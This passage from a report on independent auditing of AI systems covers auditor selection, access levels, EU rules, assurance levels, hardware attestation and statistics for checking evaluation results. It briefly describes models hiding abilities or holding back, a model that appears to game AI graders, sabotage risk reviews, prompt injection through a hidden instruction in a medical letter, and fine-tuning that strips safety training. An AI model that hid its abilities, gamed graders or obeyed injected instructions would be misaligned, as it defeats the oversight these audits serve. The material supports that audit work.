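The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements at some of the plants showed that the true share was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement would be unlikely to produce.

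Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system were false passes, where the auditor reported a plant as within the limit when it was not. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms.

Pollution from plants in the new system also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. This average effect was modest and came mostly from the worst polluters, presumably because their managers realised that a bad reading would now reach the regulator. Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment more widely in 2015.

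### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face the same incentive. Illinois has chosen essentially Gujarat's old arrangement, in which the audited company selects and pays the auditor, although it adds disclosure rules and a ban on results-based pay. The experiment is a strong reason to expect trouble from that arrangement, but it does not show that AI auditors already mislead people as much as Gujarat's auditors did, many of whom apparently reported numbers they had not properly measured.

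The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the higher fee or the repeat measurements. A legislature that adopts only random assignment, because it is the easiest part to write into law, should expect a smaller effect.

Repeat measurements are the hardest part to transfer to AI audits. A factory chimney has a legal limit and a standard instrument for measuring its emissions. The benefits assistant is fairly similar, with a 3% limit on wrongful refusals. If the first auditor has kept the files and version records, a second team can rerun 100 of the claims and compare the results. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a frontier developer's senior safety staff have real authority, and paying them for accuracy would make little sense because there is no true figure to compare their answers with.

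Soft pressure probably also causes a different kind of failure from the one in Gujarat. An AI auditor who wants another contract has little need to invent a score when they can avoid looking into something or describe a serious finding mildly. Rerunning the auditor's tests would not reveal the tests they chose to skip, so the second team would also have to review the audit's scope.

Random assignment also depends on having a large pool of companies and auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a market of audit firms that could all do much the same job. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers and few qualified auditors, so a random draw would keep selecting the same auditors, and each would soon know every developer well.

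### The case against assignment by the state

An auditor that has worked with a developer for two years knows its systems and which of its engineers to ask. A new auditor sent by the state may spend much of the first audit learning this. A developer that chooses its own auditor can also look for the right specialist, such as a biologist to examine tests for pathogen risks. An official with little technical knowledge might just send the next auditor on the list.

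Companies could also cooperate less with an auditor they did not choose. Staff can, for example, answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing else. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that legal requirements can make it harder for assessors to get the support they need for deeper changes in a company. He and his colleagues found that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. His argument concerns mandatory assessment in general, but it applies more strongly when the company did not choose the auditor.

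Bauer-Kahan sees the opposite danger, that companies will stage tests to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Good relations can also make auditors less critical. Chiodo warns in Krywko's article that auditors who have a desk in the company and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

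Lost expertise seems easier to restore than lost independence. The state could pick an auditor at random from those with the right specialists for the developer, and keep it in place for three years so it has time to learn. The developer could object to a named conflict of interest but could not choose the replacement. A levy would pay for the audit and for a second team to re-examine part of it.

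For frontier developers, this will have to wait until there are enough qualified auditors to make a draw worthwhile. Products like the benefits assistant could start sooner, because many more firms can learn to test them. Someone who did not approve the purchase of the assistant should choose its auditor. The agency is not the vendor, but once it has spent public money on the assistant, it may not be eager to learn that the assistant refuses valid claims.

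## Getting the access an audit needs

An independent auditor with the right specialists can still check very little if the company offers only a login and a week. What else the auditor needs depends on what it is checking. It needs the finished product, a supply of claim files and enough time to measure the benefits assistant's wrongful refusals. But it needs to search the training data to check the vendor's statement that the model was never trained on those files, and extra time with the product is a poor substitute.

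Deeper access takes more of the company's staff time and raises the risk of a leak, so an auditor should ask for the least access that can test each claim. If the company refuses, the auditor should report the claim as unverified. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also treat a refusal without good reason as evidence against the company, as standards for financial audits allow.

### Queries alone

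An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs has "black-box" access. This is enough to count, for example, the wrongful refusals in 1,000 claims. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because queries give concrete evidence about the system. Queries also work regardless of how the system is built inside.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of the limits of black-box access. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they pick the ones they think matter, and the results depend on those choices. As with red-teaming, finding no faults does not show that there are none.

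Black-box auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the assistant ignores an instruction hidden in a medical letter, the model may have rejected the instruction, or a filter may have deleted it before the model saw it. If it was the filter, the model may follow a similar instruction that gets past it. Asking the assistant to explain itself won't reliably show which happened, because a language model's explanation of a decision often differs from the actual cause.

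While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there will always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues quote this statement and call it unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for average performance, since an auditor would learn the assistant's error rate much faster from test claims than from code. It is much weaker for rare failures and for abilities that a company has trained its model to hide.

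### Probabilities, reasoning traces and missing safeguards

A language model writes its answer in small pieces and gives each possible next piece a probability. An auditor who can only query the assistant sees just that it recommended approval. The probabilities might show that refusal was almost as likely, which would otherwise take many runs to discover. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such probabilities make estimates of a model's behaviour more accurate. They do not show whether a confident answer is correct, and outsiders can use them to work out trade secrets such as the model's size.

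Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor who reads this trace might notice the assistant treating a missing payslip as a sign of fraud. Traces also help distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. Auditors can investigate anything suspicious in a trace, but because a trace may leave out what decided the answer, finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

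To test what a model can do, the auditor needs a version without safeguards. Developers can switch off the filters around a model, and some also keep a "helpful-only" version that they never trained to refuse harmful requests. If a developer claims that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen, tests on the public version may only show that the model refuses to help, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. To test a claim about the assistant's everyday error rate, the auditor needs the version the agency uses, with every safeguard on.

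### Weights and activations

With "white-box" access, an auditor can inspect a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, the values it computes while processing an input. The auditor can also calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. Software can use gradients to search for an attack systematically instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on openly available models and then trying them on the closed ones. An attacker can therefore benefit from white-box methods even when the company gives auditors only black-box access.

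An auditor who can fine-tune the model (train it further) can check whether an ability is absent or only suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

Access to activations can help an auditor test claims that a model does not use certain information. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. Casper and colleagues consider it stronger evidence that the chatbot will not pander if software cannot detect from the activations whether a user said they were conservative or liberal. An auditor could run the same test for claimants' nationality in the benefits assistant. If the software could detect nationality, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model may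 represent a claimant's nationality without using it in the decision.

These methods are imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and an auditor without the skill to use them gains little from the weights.

### Training data, documents and interviews

Some facts about a system are not in the model, or are very hard to recover from it. Casper and colleagues call access to these facts "outside-the-box" access. An auditor who has the training data can search it for the test claims and for unrepresentative or illegal material. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

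Internal documents can show whether the vendor ran a test ten times and reported the best result. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three degrees of disclosure. At the lowest, the company only makes a statement, as when OpenAI told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. In the middle, the company describes its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the highest, it provides full reports and transcripts, which let the auditor find mistakes the company did not notice.

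An auditor can confirm from a document that a manager signed the release form. But the auditor has to interview people, preferably including some who report to that manager, to learn whether the manager had read the test results or could have said no. The Illinois audit must assess whether senior staff have real authority, and an auditor would learn more about that from a week of interviews than from a copy of the model's weights.

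### The same label can mean different access

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access, each combining access to the model with access to information. AL1 gives black-box access and minimal information, and they suggest it for minor updates or low-risk models. For significantly more capable releases, they suggest AL2, which adds a partial view of the model's internals ("grey-box" access) and substantial information. AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for instance when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

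People already use these labels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British think tank RUSI, adopts the three levels but puts raw reasoning traces in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues list them under black-box access. Charnock and colleagues class access to the raw scores behind the output probabilities as grey-box, but Brundage and colleagues include it in an arrangement they call black-box.

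Two audits could both be called "black-box" and rest on quite different evidence. An audit contract should therefore list what the auditor gets, including the model versions, the filters it can switch off, and the number of queries and days it is allowed. The finished report should repeat the list, because readers need it to interpret the results.

### Access rights in EU law

For the few systems that need a notified body, the AI Act grants access in a set order. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page gives the text:

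- Under point 4.3, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, where relevant and as far as its task requires. This can be remote access.
- Under point 4.4, it can go on to the further tests described earlier, including its own.
- Under point 4.5, it can examine the model and its relevant parameters if this is necessary to assess conformity. It must first exhaust all other reasonable means and then submit a reasoned request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

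The provider must also let the notified body into the premises where it designs, develops and tests the system.

Access to training data comes surprisingly early in this order, given that Charnock and colleagues place direct searches of a company's datasets at their highest level of disclosure. Leaving the model until last makes sense for checking a claim about error rates, which doesn't require the parameters, but it works poorly for finding hidden weaknesses. The notified body must first show that weaker methods were insufficient, but the main problem with those methods is that an assessor may not know what they missed.

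A provider that builds on another company's model may have neither the weights nor the original training data to give assessors. The agreement that the Act requires between the two companies should therefore also cover assessors' access.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, has broader terms. Under the code, outside evaluators should get adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, raw outputs, reasoning traces and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The developer also has to supply relevant information, enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers who can help fix bugs that would make the model look less capable than it is.

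The code also requires that evaluators have enough time. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most evaluations, so a shorter period does not automatically break the code. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can seldom design a new test or repeat one that failed.

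"Adequate" and "as appropriate" give developers wide discretion over how much access to provide. Charnock and colleagues believe that even AL1 can count as appropriate access under the code, as current "best practice". That seems too lenient for most evaluations, because the code calls for state-of-the-art methods of bringing out a model's abilities, including fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues classify as more than black-box access.

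### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit of a whole company needs access to more than its models. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) specify what such an audit would involve and how much readers could rely on it.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | A conclusion it could support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; reasoning traces; some internal documents; a few key staff | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the paperwork |
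| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Part of the models' internals; safety files and decision records; samples of training data and logs; staff from several departments | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
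| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all computing hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements, but assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it. At AAL-3 the auditor gives up most of that trust, and someone other than the company must pay it. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues have in mind arms-control treaties, such as a possible agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

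Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

AAL-1, the minimum that Brundage and colleagues recommend for all frontier AI, is a low bar. They concede that in some other fields an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit. It is reasonable to include it because it gives better evidence than a company's own assessment, as they argue, but a customer who reads "independently audited at AAL-1" may well assume it offers more assurance than that.

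The scale also combines scope, access and duration in one number. An auditor might spend two weeks with full access to the weights and never interview anyone. No level describes that audit well, and giving it the lowest number would hide what the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches that need more rigorous definitions, and for now two auditors could easily disagree about whether an engagement reached AAL-2. Several of the authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain business if developers adopted the scale, which is a reason to have other people write the final definitions.

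### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR examine its internal arguments about risk several times. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the work of the people using it. METR saw drafts with and without redactions, and Anthropic gave it further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately.

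In March 2026 METR examined Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved some parts. METR received the unredacted version, which contained five passages that the public did not see. It also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

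A later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), was more critical. It found that Anthropic's section on the catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development did not adequately support its conclusion, and it criticised the section's use of survey evidence. METR published both the original and the updated review, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. Publishing both reviews is good practice because readers can see what changed while the company and the reviewer were talking.

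The non-public evidence in these reviews came from Anthropic. A reviewer can find a weak argument in such material, as METR did, but can't confirm from it that the company supplied every unfavourable result or described its internal tests correctly. Such a review also starts from the company's account, so it may miss dangers that nobody at the company thought of. METR saw some documents typical of AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, but an AAL-2 auditor would do more than read them.

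METR also tried starting from its own questions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. Every audit report with redactions should include a similar statement, since readers can't judge the importance of a passage they haven't seen.

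These arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) writes that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and urges it to do so next time.

### Protecting the company's secrets

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. A competitor with a copy of the weights could run the model without paying for its development, and a criminal could remove its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, rate permission to change a model's weights as the riskiest kind of access. Queries and test results are among the least risky, but someone who can only send queries may still collect enough answers to train a partial copy of the model.

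A company can reduce these risks by granting access in stages. The auditor begins with the public product and the documents, then asks for more only when checking a claim requires it. The auditor's accounts expire automatically, and each team member sees only what their task requires. For deeper tests, Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs those tests on the real ones. This keeps the weights on the company's servers, but the auditor can't easily follow up a surprising result.

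Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, on devices it supplies and monitors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear sites around the world. Working on site gives auditors more freedom than a remote connection, but they may grow too friendly with the staff. The company can reduce that risk by providing the room only on the days auditors need it.

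Confidentiality terms cover what auditors remember after the audit. Casper and colleagues argue that, with suitable contracts and penalties, auditors need not pose a greater risk of leaks than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to recruit. The terms should name the secrets they protect, such as weights and source code. If they cover "all information obtained during the audit", the benefits assistant's vendor could use them to stop auditors from disclosing the assistant's rate of wrongful refusals.

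The auditor also has information to protect, especially its test questions. Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies log auditors' sessions and review their queries for signs of theft. But the EU code forbids developers to store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. Both sides could get most of what they want if the company recorded who connected, when, and how much data left its servers, while a third party kept the contents of the sessions and opened them only if a leak was suspected.

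### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

A vendor could give the auditor a careful, expensive model and sell the agency a cheaper one. Perhaps more often, it would update the assistant after the test. Under AAL-2, auditors compare the statistical signatures of the tested and deployed versions, checking whether both respond to the same inputs in the same way. This needs no special equipment and should catch an obvious swap, but it can miss a change that affects only rare inputs.

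Cryptography can give a stronger guarantee. For the benefits assistant, it could work like this:

1. The vendor and the auditor agree which files make up the tested version, including the model's weights, the vendor's instructions, the filters, the settings and the program that runs them.
2. A standard calculation called a hash turns these files into a short string of characters, the fingerprint. If anyone alters a single weight, the fingerprint changes completely, and there is no known practical way to make a different set of files with the same fingerprint. The auditor can record the string without seeing the weights. At this point, though, the vendor could still fingerprint one model and run another.
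3. The vendor therefore loads the files into a secure enclave, a part of a processor that even the machine's administrators should be unable to read or alter. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program as it starts. The program, which the auditor has inspected, then takes the fingerprint of the other files as it loads them.
4. The auditor sends the enclave a random number. The processor returns a statement containing both fingerprints, the random number and the key for an encrypted connection, and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This is hardware attestation. The random number shows that the statement is new, and the connection key shows that the auditor's test claims go to this enclave and no other.
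5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate, runs the tests over that connection, and puts the fingerprints in the audit report.
6. After the sale, the agency's computers demand a fresh statement each time they connect to the assistant. If the fingerprints differ from those in the report, they refuse the connection.

If every step works, the agency knows that it is using the files the auditor tested, but not whether the tests were good or whether the vendor kept the test claims out of the training data. The fingerprint also covers only the files on the list. If the list omits the vendor's instructions to the model, the vendor can tell the same model to refuse more claims without changing the fingerprint. The agency's databases can't be on the list because they change every day, so new data could lead the tested assistant to make new mistakes.

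Attestation also can't show what runs on servers that nobody checks. A frontier developer could prove which model serves its customers while running a more dangerous one internally, so AAL-3 and AAL-4 also require an account of the company's computing power. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a hardware flaw could let someone forge a statement.

A mismatch can occur without cheating, because converting the weights to a more compact format changes the fingerprint even if the assistant's answers stay almost the same. The certifier has to decide in advance which changes require a new test.

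This technology is not yet routine in AI audits. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations in secure enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools need to be more efficient at large scale. The EU code may help because it calls for developers to protect unreleased weights with attested hardware where appropriate. A developer that installs this hardware for security could also use it to show an auditor which model is running.

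### Legal protection for testers

A tester who tries to break a system can look much like a criminal. Terms of service meant to deter misuse may also forbid honest safety tests, and researchers fear that companies will suspend their accounts or sue them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want "safe harbours", which are promises or laws that protect people who test in good faith.

In their version, testers must follow disclosed rules, report what they find responsibly, and neither take nor misuse sensitive data. In return, they get protection from lawsuits over authorised testing and from losing their accounts. In a dispute, they must show that they met these conditions. A company can offer much of this itself by publishing what it permits, providing a channel for reports and promising not to retaliate. Hurel and colleagues would write similar protection into evaluators' contracts, along with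 a duty to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours.

A promise from one company may not be enough to protect an auditor. Suppose a welfare charity wants to upload a fake medical letter containing a hidden instruction, to see whether the benefits assistant obeys it. The vendor can promise not to sue, but it can't give permission on behalf of the agency, whose databases the attack might reach, or the model's developer, which might close the vendor's account after detecting the attack. The charity needs permission from all three, and it should use a test copy with invented claimants so that it doesn't expose anyone's records. Even then, a private promise generally doesn't bind a prosecutor, so legislators would have to deal with criminal liability.

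Hired auditors face a different legal risk. A developer could sue them over an unfavourable report that hurt its sales, and a small auditing firm might not survive the case even if it won. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore turn down the most dangerous systems, where outside checks matter most. They support some legal protection for auditors, but not so much that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when someone gets hurt. For the benefits assistant, the law could protect an auditor that honestly reports a high rate of wrongful refusals, while still holding liable an auditor that never ran the tests.

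## Checking evaluation results

The benefits assistant's vendor reports 30 wrongful refusals in 1,000 test claims, a rate of 3%. To check a figure like this, an auditor confirms what the test measures, inspects the test items and the scoring, reruns a sample and calculates the uncertainty. The auditor then looks for reasons a correct figure could still mislead.

### What the percentage means

The vendor divided the 30 wrongful refusals by all 1,000 claims to get 3%, but the assistant can only wrongly refuse people who are entitled to the money. If experts would approve 600 of the claims, it wrongly refused 30 of those 600, or 5%. Both figures are correct. The robustness clause counts all drafts, so the auditor has to judge the vendor on the 3%, but should also report the 5% because it is the risk an entitled claimant faces.

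Published tests can be just as easy to misread. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score measures efficiency. For each level, the scorers divide the human's number of moves by the model's and square the result, so a model that needs 100 moves where a human needs 10 gets 1%. A model that solved every level with 1.4 times as many moves as the human would score about 50%, which a reader could mistake for solving half the games.

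The auditor also has to check which human players the model is compared with. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, its scoring used the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, compared the model's moves with those of the median player who finished each level. Both baselines are sensible, but the median player is easier to beat.

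### Test items and leaks into training

An auditor should read a random sample of the test items and every item the system failed. This can reveal wrong answer keys, duplicates, and types of claim that the vendor left out. The auditor should also compare the number of items in the test plan with the number scored, because some results may be missing. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a grid of answers by 19 AI models to 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. Only 39% of the grid's cells contain a result. If two models answered different questions, their averages are not directly comparable.

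Some developers do not disclose how many items they used. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes how the company tested the model, omits this number for an internal test for made-up answers. Without it, nobody outside the company can calculate the result's uncertainty.

A model can also score well by recalling answers if test items have leaked into its training data, which evaluators call contamination. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* says that some of the benchmark's questions are kept private for this reason, and that scores on them are periodically compared with scores on the public ones.

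The benefits assistant's auditor could do the same with old and new claims. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 2% of the claims in the vendor's old test set and 5% of newly closed ones. Either leakage or harder new claims could explain the difference. Running an unrelated model on both sets helps to tell which. If that model does equally well on both, leakage is the more likely explanation.

Searching the training data for the test claims is more direct, but does not catch every form of the problem. The vendor could avoid training the model on the claims and still adjust the assistant's written instructions until it gets all of them right. Only new test items reveal this kind of overfitting. The Decoder reports an extreme case in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using software that people had built by hand for the task, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

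### Graders make mistakes too

To score a draft's reasons, vendors increasingly use another language model as the grader, and its errors can change the result considerably.

Suppose 3% of drafts have inadequate reasons. The grader misses 20% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the good drafts. It then reports a fault rate of 4.3%, and almost half of the drafts it flags are fine. If the auditor knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

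true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives 0.023 ÷ 0.78, or about 3%. The error rates have to come from a sample that people graded without seeing the automatic scores, and they may not hold for another system or kind of claim.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) provides a good example of checking an AI grader against human graders. Four people independently graded 168 images that the AI had already scored, without knowing its scores or which experimental condition each image came from. On average, two people gave the same grade only 58% of the time. The AI grader agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with each other, and it matched their majority grade 68% of the time. The researchers concluded that replacing it with a fifth person would not make the grading more reliable.

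To get enough unusual cases, they sampled seven images for every combination of condition and automatic score, which overrepresented rare scores. They then weighted the results back to the real proportions, a step that is easy to overlook. An auditor who checks 50 flagged drafts and 50 unflagged ones has to do the same, because the full set may contain 20 unflagged drafts for every flagged one.

Agreement with people is a limited guarantee when people disagree widely with each other. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence from education, including a study in which 28 graders of computing work used the same marking guide but graded with almost no consistency. In a British clinical examination for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. Caseworkers probably vary as well, which is why the robustness clause does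 not rely on a single caseworker.

Adding test items does not correct a grader's bias. If an AI grader favours one system's writing style, it will do so as much on the thousandth item as on the first. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined four tests that use AI graders. On three of them, a single grader never reached the usual standard of reliability, however many items the researchers assumed. On the fourth, one grader needed 153 items to match two graders with 30 items each, so a second grader would have cut the amount of grading by more than half. These results depend on which AI graders the researchers included.

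Some models may also be good at getting high marks from graders. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but it is a good reason to have people grade some of the drafts that received top marks, as well as the doubtful ones.

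### Rerunning a sample

The auditor next confirms that the version under test is the one in the vendor's report, then reruns part of the test. Language models give varying answers, so the results won't match exactly. If the true rate of wrongful refusals is 3%, a rerun of 100 randomly chosen claims will produce five or more wrongful refusals nearly one time in five. Eight or more would happen only about one time in 100, so the auditor should ask the vendor for an explanation.

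A rerun of this size catches gross misreporting but not a small exaggeration. If the auditor suspects that the vendor hid failures, drawing the sample only from claims the vendor recorded as correct is more efficient.

Outsiders can also run their own tests. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings (OpenAI, 2025). Rivals are not neutral, but they are less likely to share the developer's blind spots. An auditor with an independent set of claims to test has the same advantage.

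### How much a sample can show

Suppose a test produces no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials, the auditor can rule out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 clean trials, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million, so testing alone will seldom be enough for very rare disasters.

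When a test does produce failures, the auditor needs to calculate a confidence limit from the observed rate. A chatbot that refuses 285 of 300 forbidden prompts meets the 95% figure in China's GB/T 45654-2025. But the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true refusal rate is at least about 92.4% (the one-sided lower limit). To show with the same confidence that the true rate is at least 95%, the chatbot would have to refuse at least 292 of the 300.

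A chatbot with a true refusal rate of 93% would reach the passing score of 285 refusals about one time in ten. If its developer ran the test ten times with fresh prompts and reported only the best result, it would have about a two in three chance of passing. Fortune reports that some AI experts suspect companies of something similar, and describes rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score as a known practice in the industry. An auditor who sees every attempt can account for the repeated testing when assessing the result.

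The vendor had 30 wrongful refusals in 1,000 claims, a rate of 3% with a one-sided upper confidence limit of about 4%. This meets a 3% limit if the clause applies to the observed rate, but it does not show that the true rate is 3% or less. To show that, the vendor would need about 20 or fewer wrongful refusals in 1,000 claims.

The clause should specify which reading applies, because the choice determines who bears the risk of an unlucky sample. If the vendor has to prove that the true rate is below 3%, a good product may fail by chance. An assistant with a true rate of 2.5% would need a test of roughly 6,800 claims to have an 80% chance of passing, and experienced caseworkers would have to decide every one again. With a true rate of 1.5%, about 650 claims would be enough. For benefit decisions, it seems fairer to put this burden on the vendor, who, unlike the claimants, can pay for more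 testing or improve the product.

### Items that resemble one another

All these calculations assume independent trials. Evaluators often create a large test with little effort by writing a few scenarios and rewording each one many times, and a model that fails one version tends to fail the others.

An evaluation might use 3,000 prompts made from 100 scenarios with 30 variants each. Statisticians measure how similar the results within a scenario are with a correlation, which is 0 if the variants behave like unrelated prompts and 1 if they always pass or fail together. If the correlation is 0.3, the auditor divides the number of prompts by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 3,000 prompts give as much information as about 309 independent ones. If none of them produced a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, ten times the 0.1% calculated from the raw count.

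Writing more variants would barely help, because even an unlimited number could not raise the effective total above 333. Doubling the number of scenarios would double the effective total. If the test produced no failures, the auditor can't use it to estimate the correlation and has to rely on results from an earlier version or assume a cautious value.

The robustness clause has the same problem, because it counts five runs of each claim. If the correlation between those runs is 0.8, the 5,000 drafts for the original files give about as much information as 1,190 independent ones, and a measured rate of 3% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The clause's two limits, 3% and 4%, differ by only that much, so 1,000 claims are barely enough to distinguish them, though easily enough to detect the 6.6% failure rate with reordered payslip fields.

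### The same model with two scores

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls which tools the model has and what it can remember.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface, and the model has to keep its own notes between moves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations. The earlier GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger gap, scoring 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one, and ARC Prize spent less on the higher-scoring run. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

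The standard harness is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, and the adapted one for showing what a model can do with features its developer provides. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores. For the benefits assistant, the auditor should use the agency's planned setup, even if another gives a better score.

A test for dangerous abilities needs the strongest realistic setup, because a low score may come from weak elicitation, meaning that the testers' prompting, tools, extra training and computing effort did not bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an accidental case. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games because the harness discarded its reasoning after every move and eventually deleted the oldest moves. It scored 38.3% with two settings changed. OpenAI has an obvious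 interest in the higher figure, but the explanation is convincing, and ARC Prize's later results for GPT-6 Astra fit it.

If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a safety limit of 20%, a model well over the limit would have passed with the first harness. OpenAI investigated because the low score was surprising and unflattering. A developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a test of whether its model can help with pathogens, because it hopes for a low score. The auditor should ask what the developer tried, how much time and computing power it spent, and how the score changed as it did so. If the auditor can raise the score substantially in a few days, the developer's figure does not show the model's full ability.

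Reading transcripts is often the quickest way to find such problems. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and reasoning traces to learn why the two models had scored below 1%. In the benefits test, a transcript might show that a database kept timing out. In a table of scores, that would look the same as a bad decision.

### Right once or right every time

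*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants.

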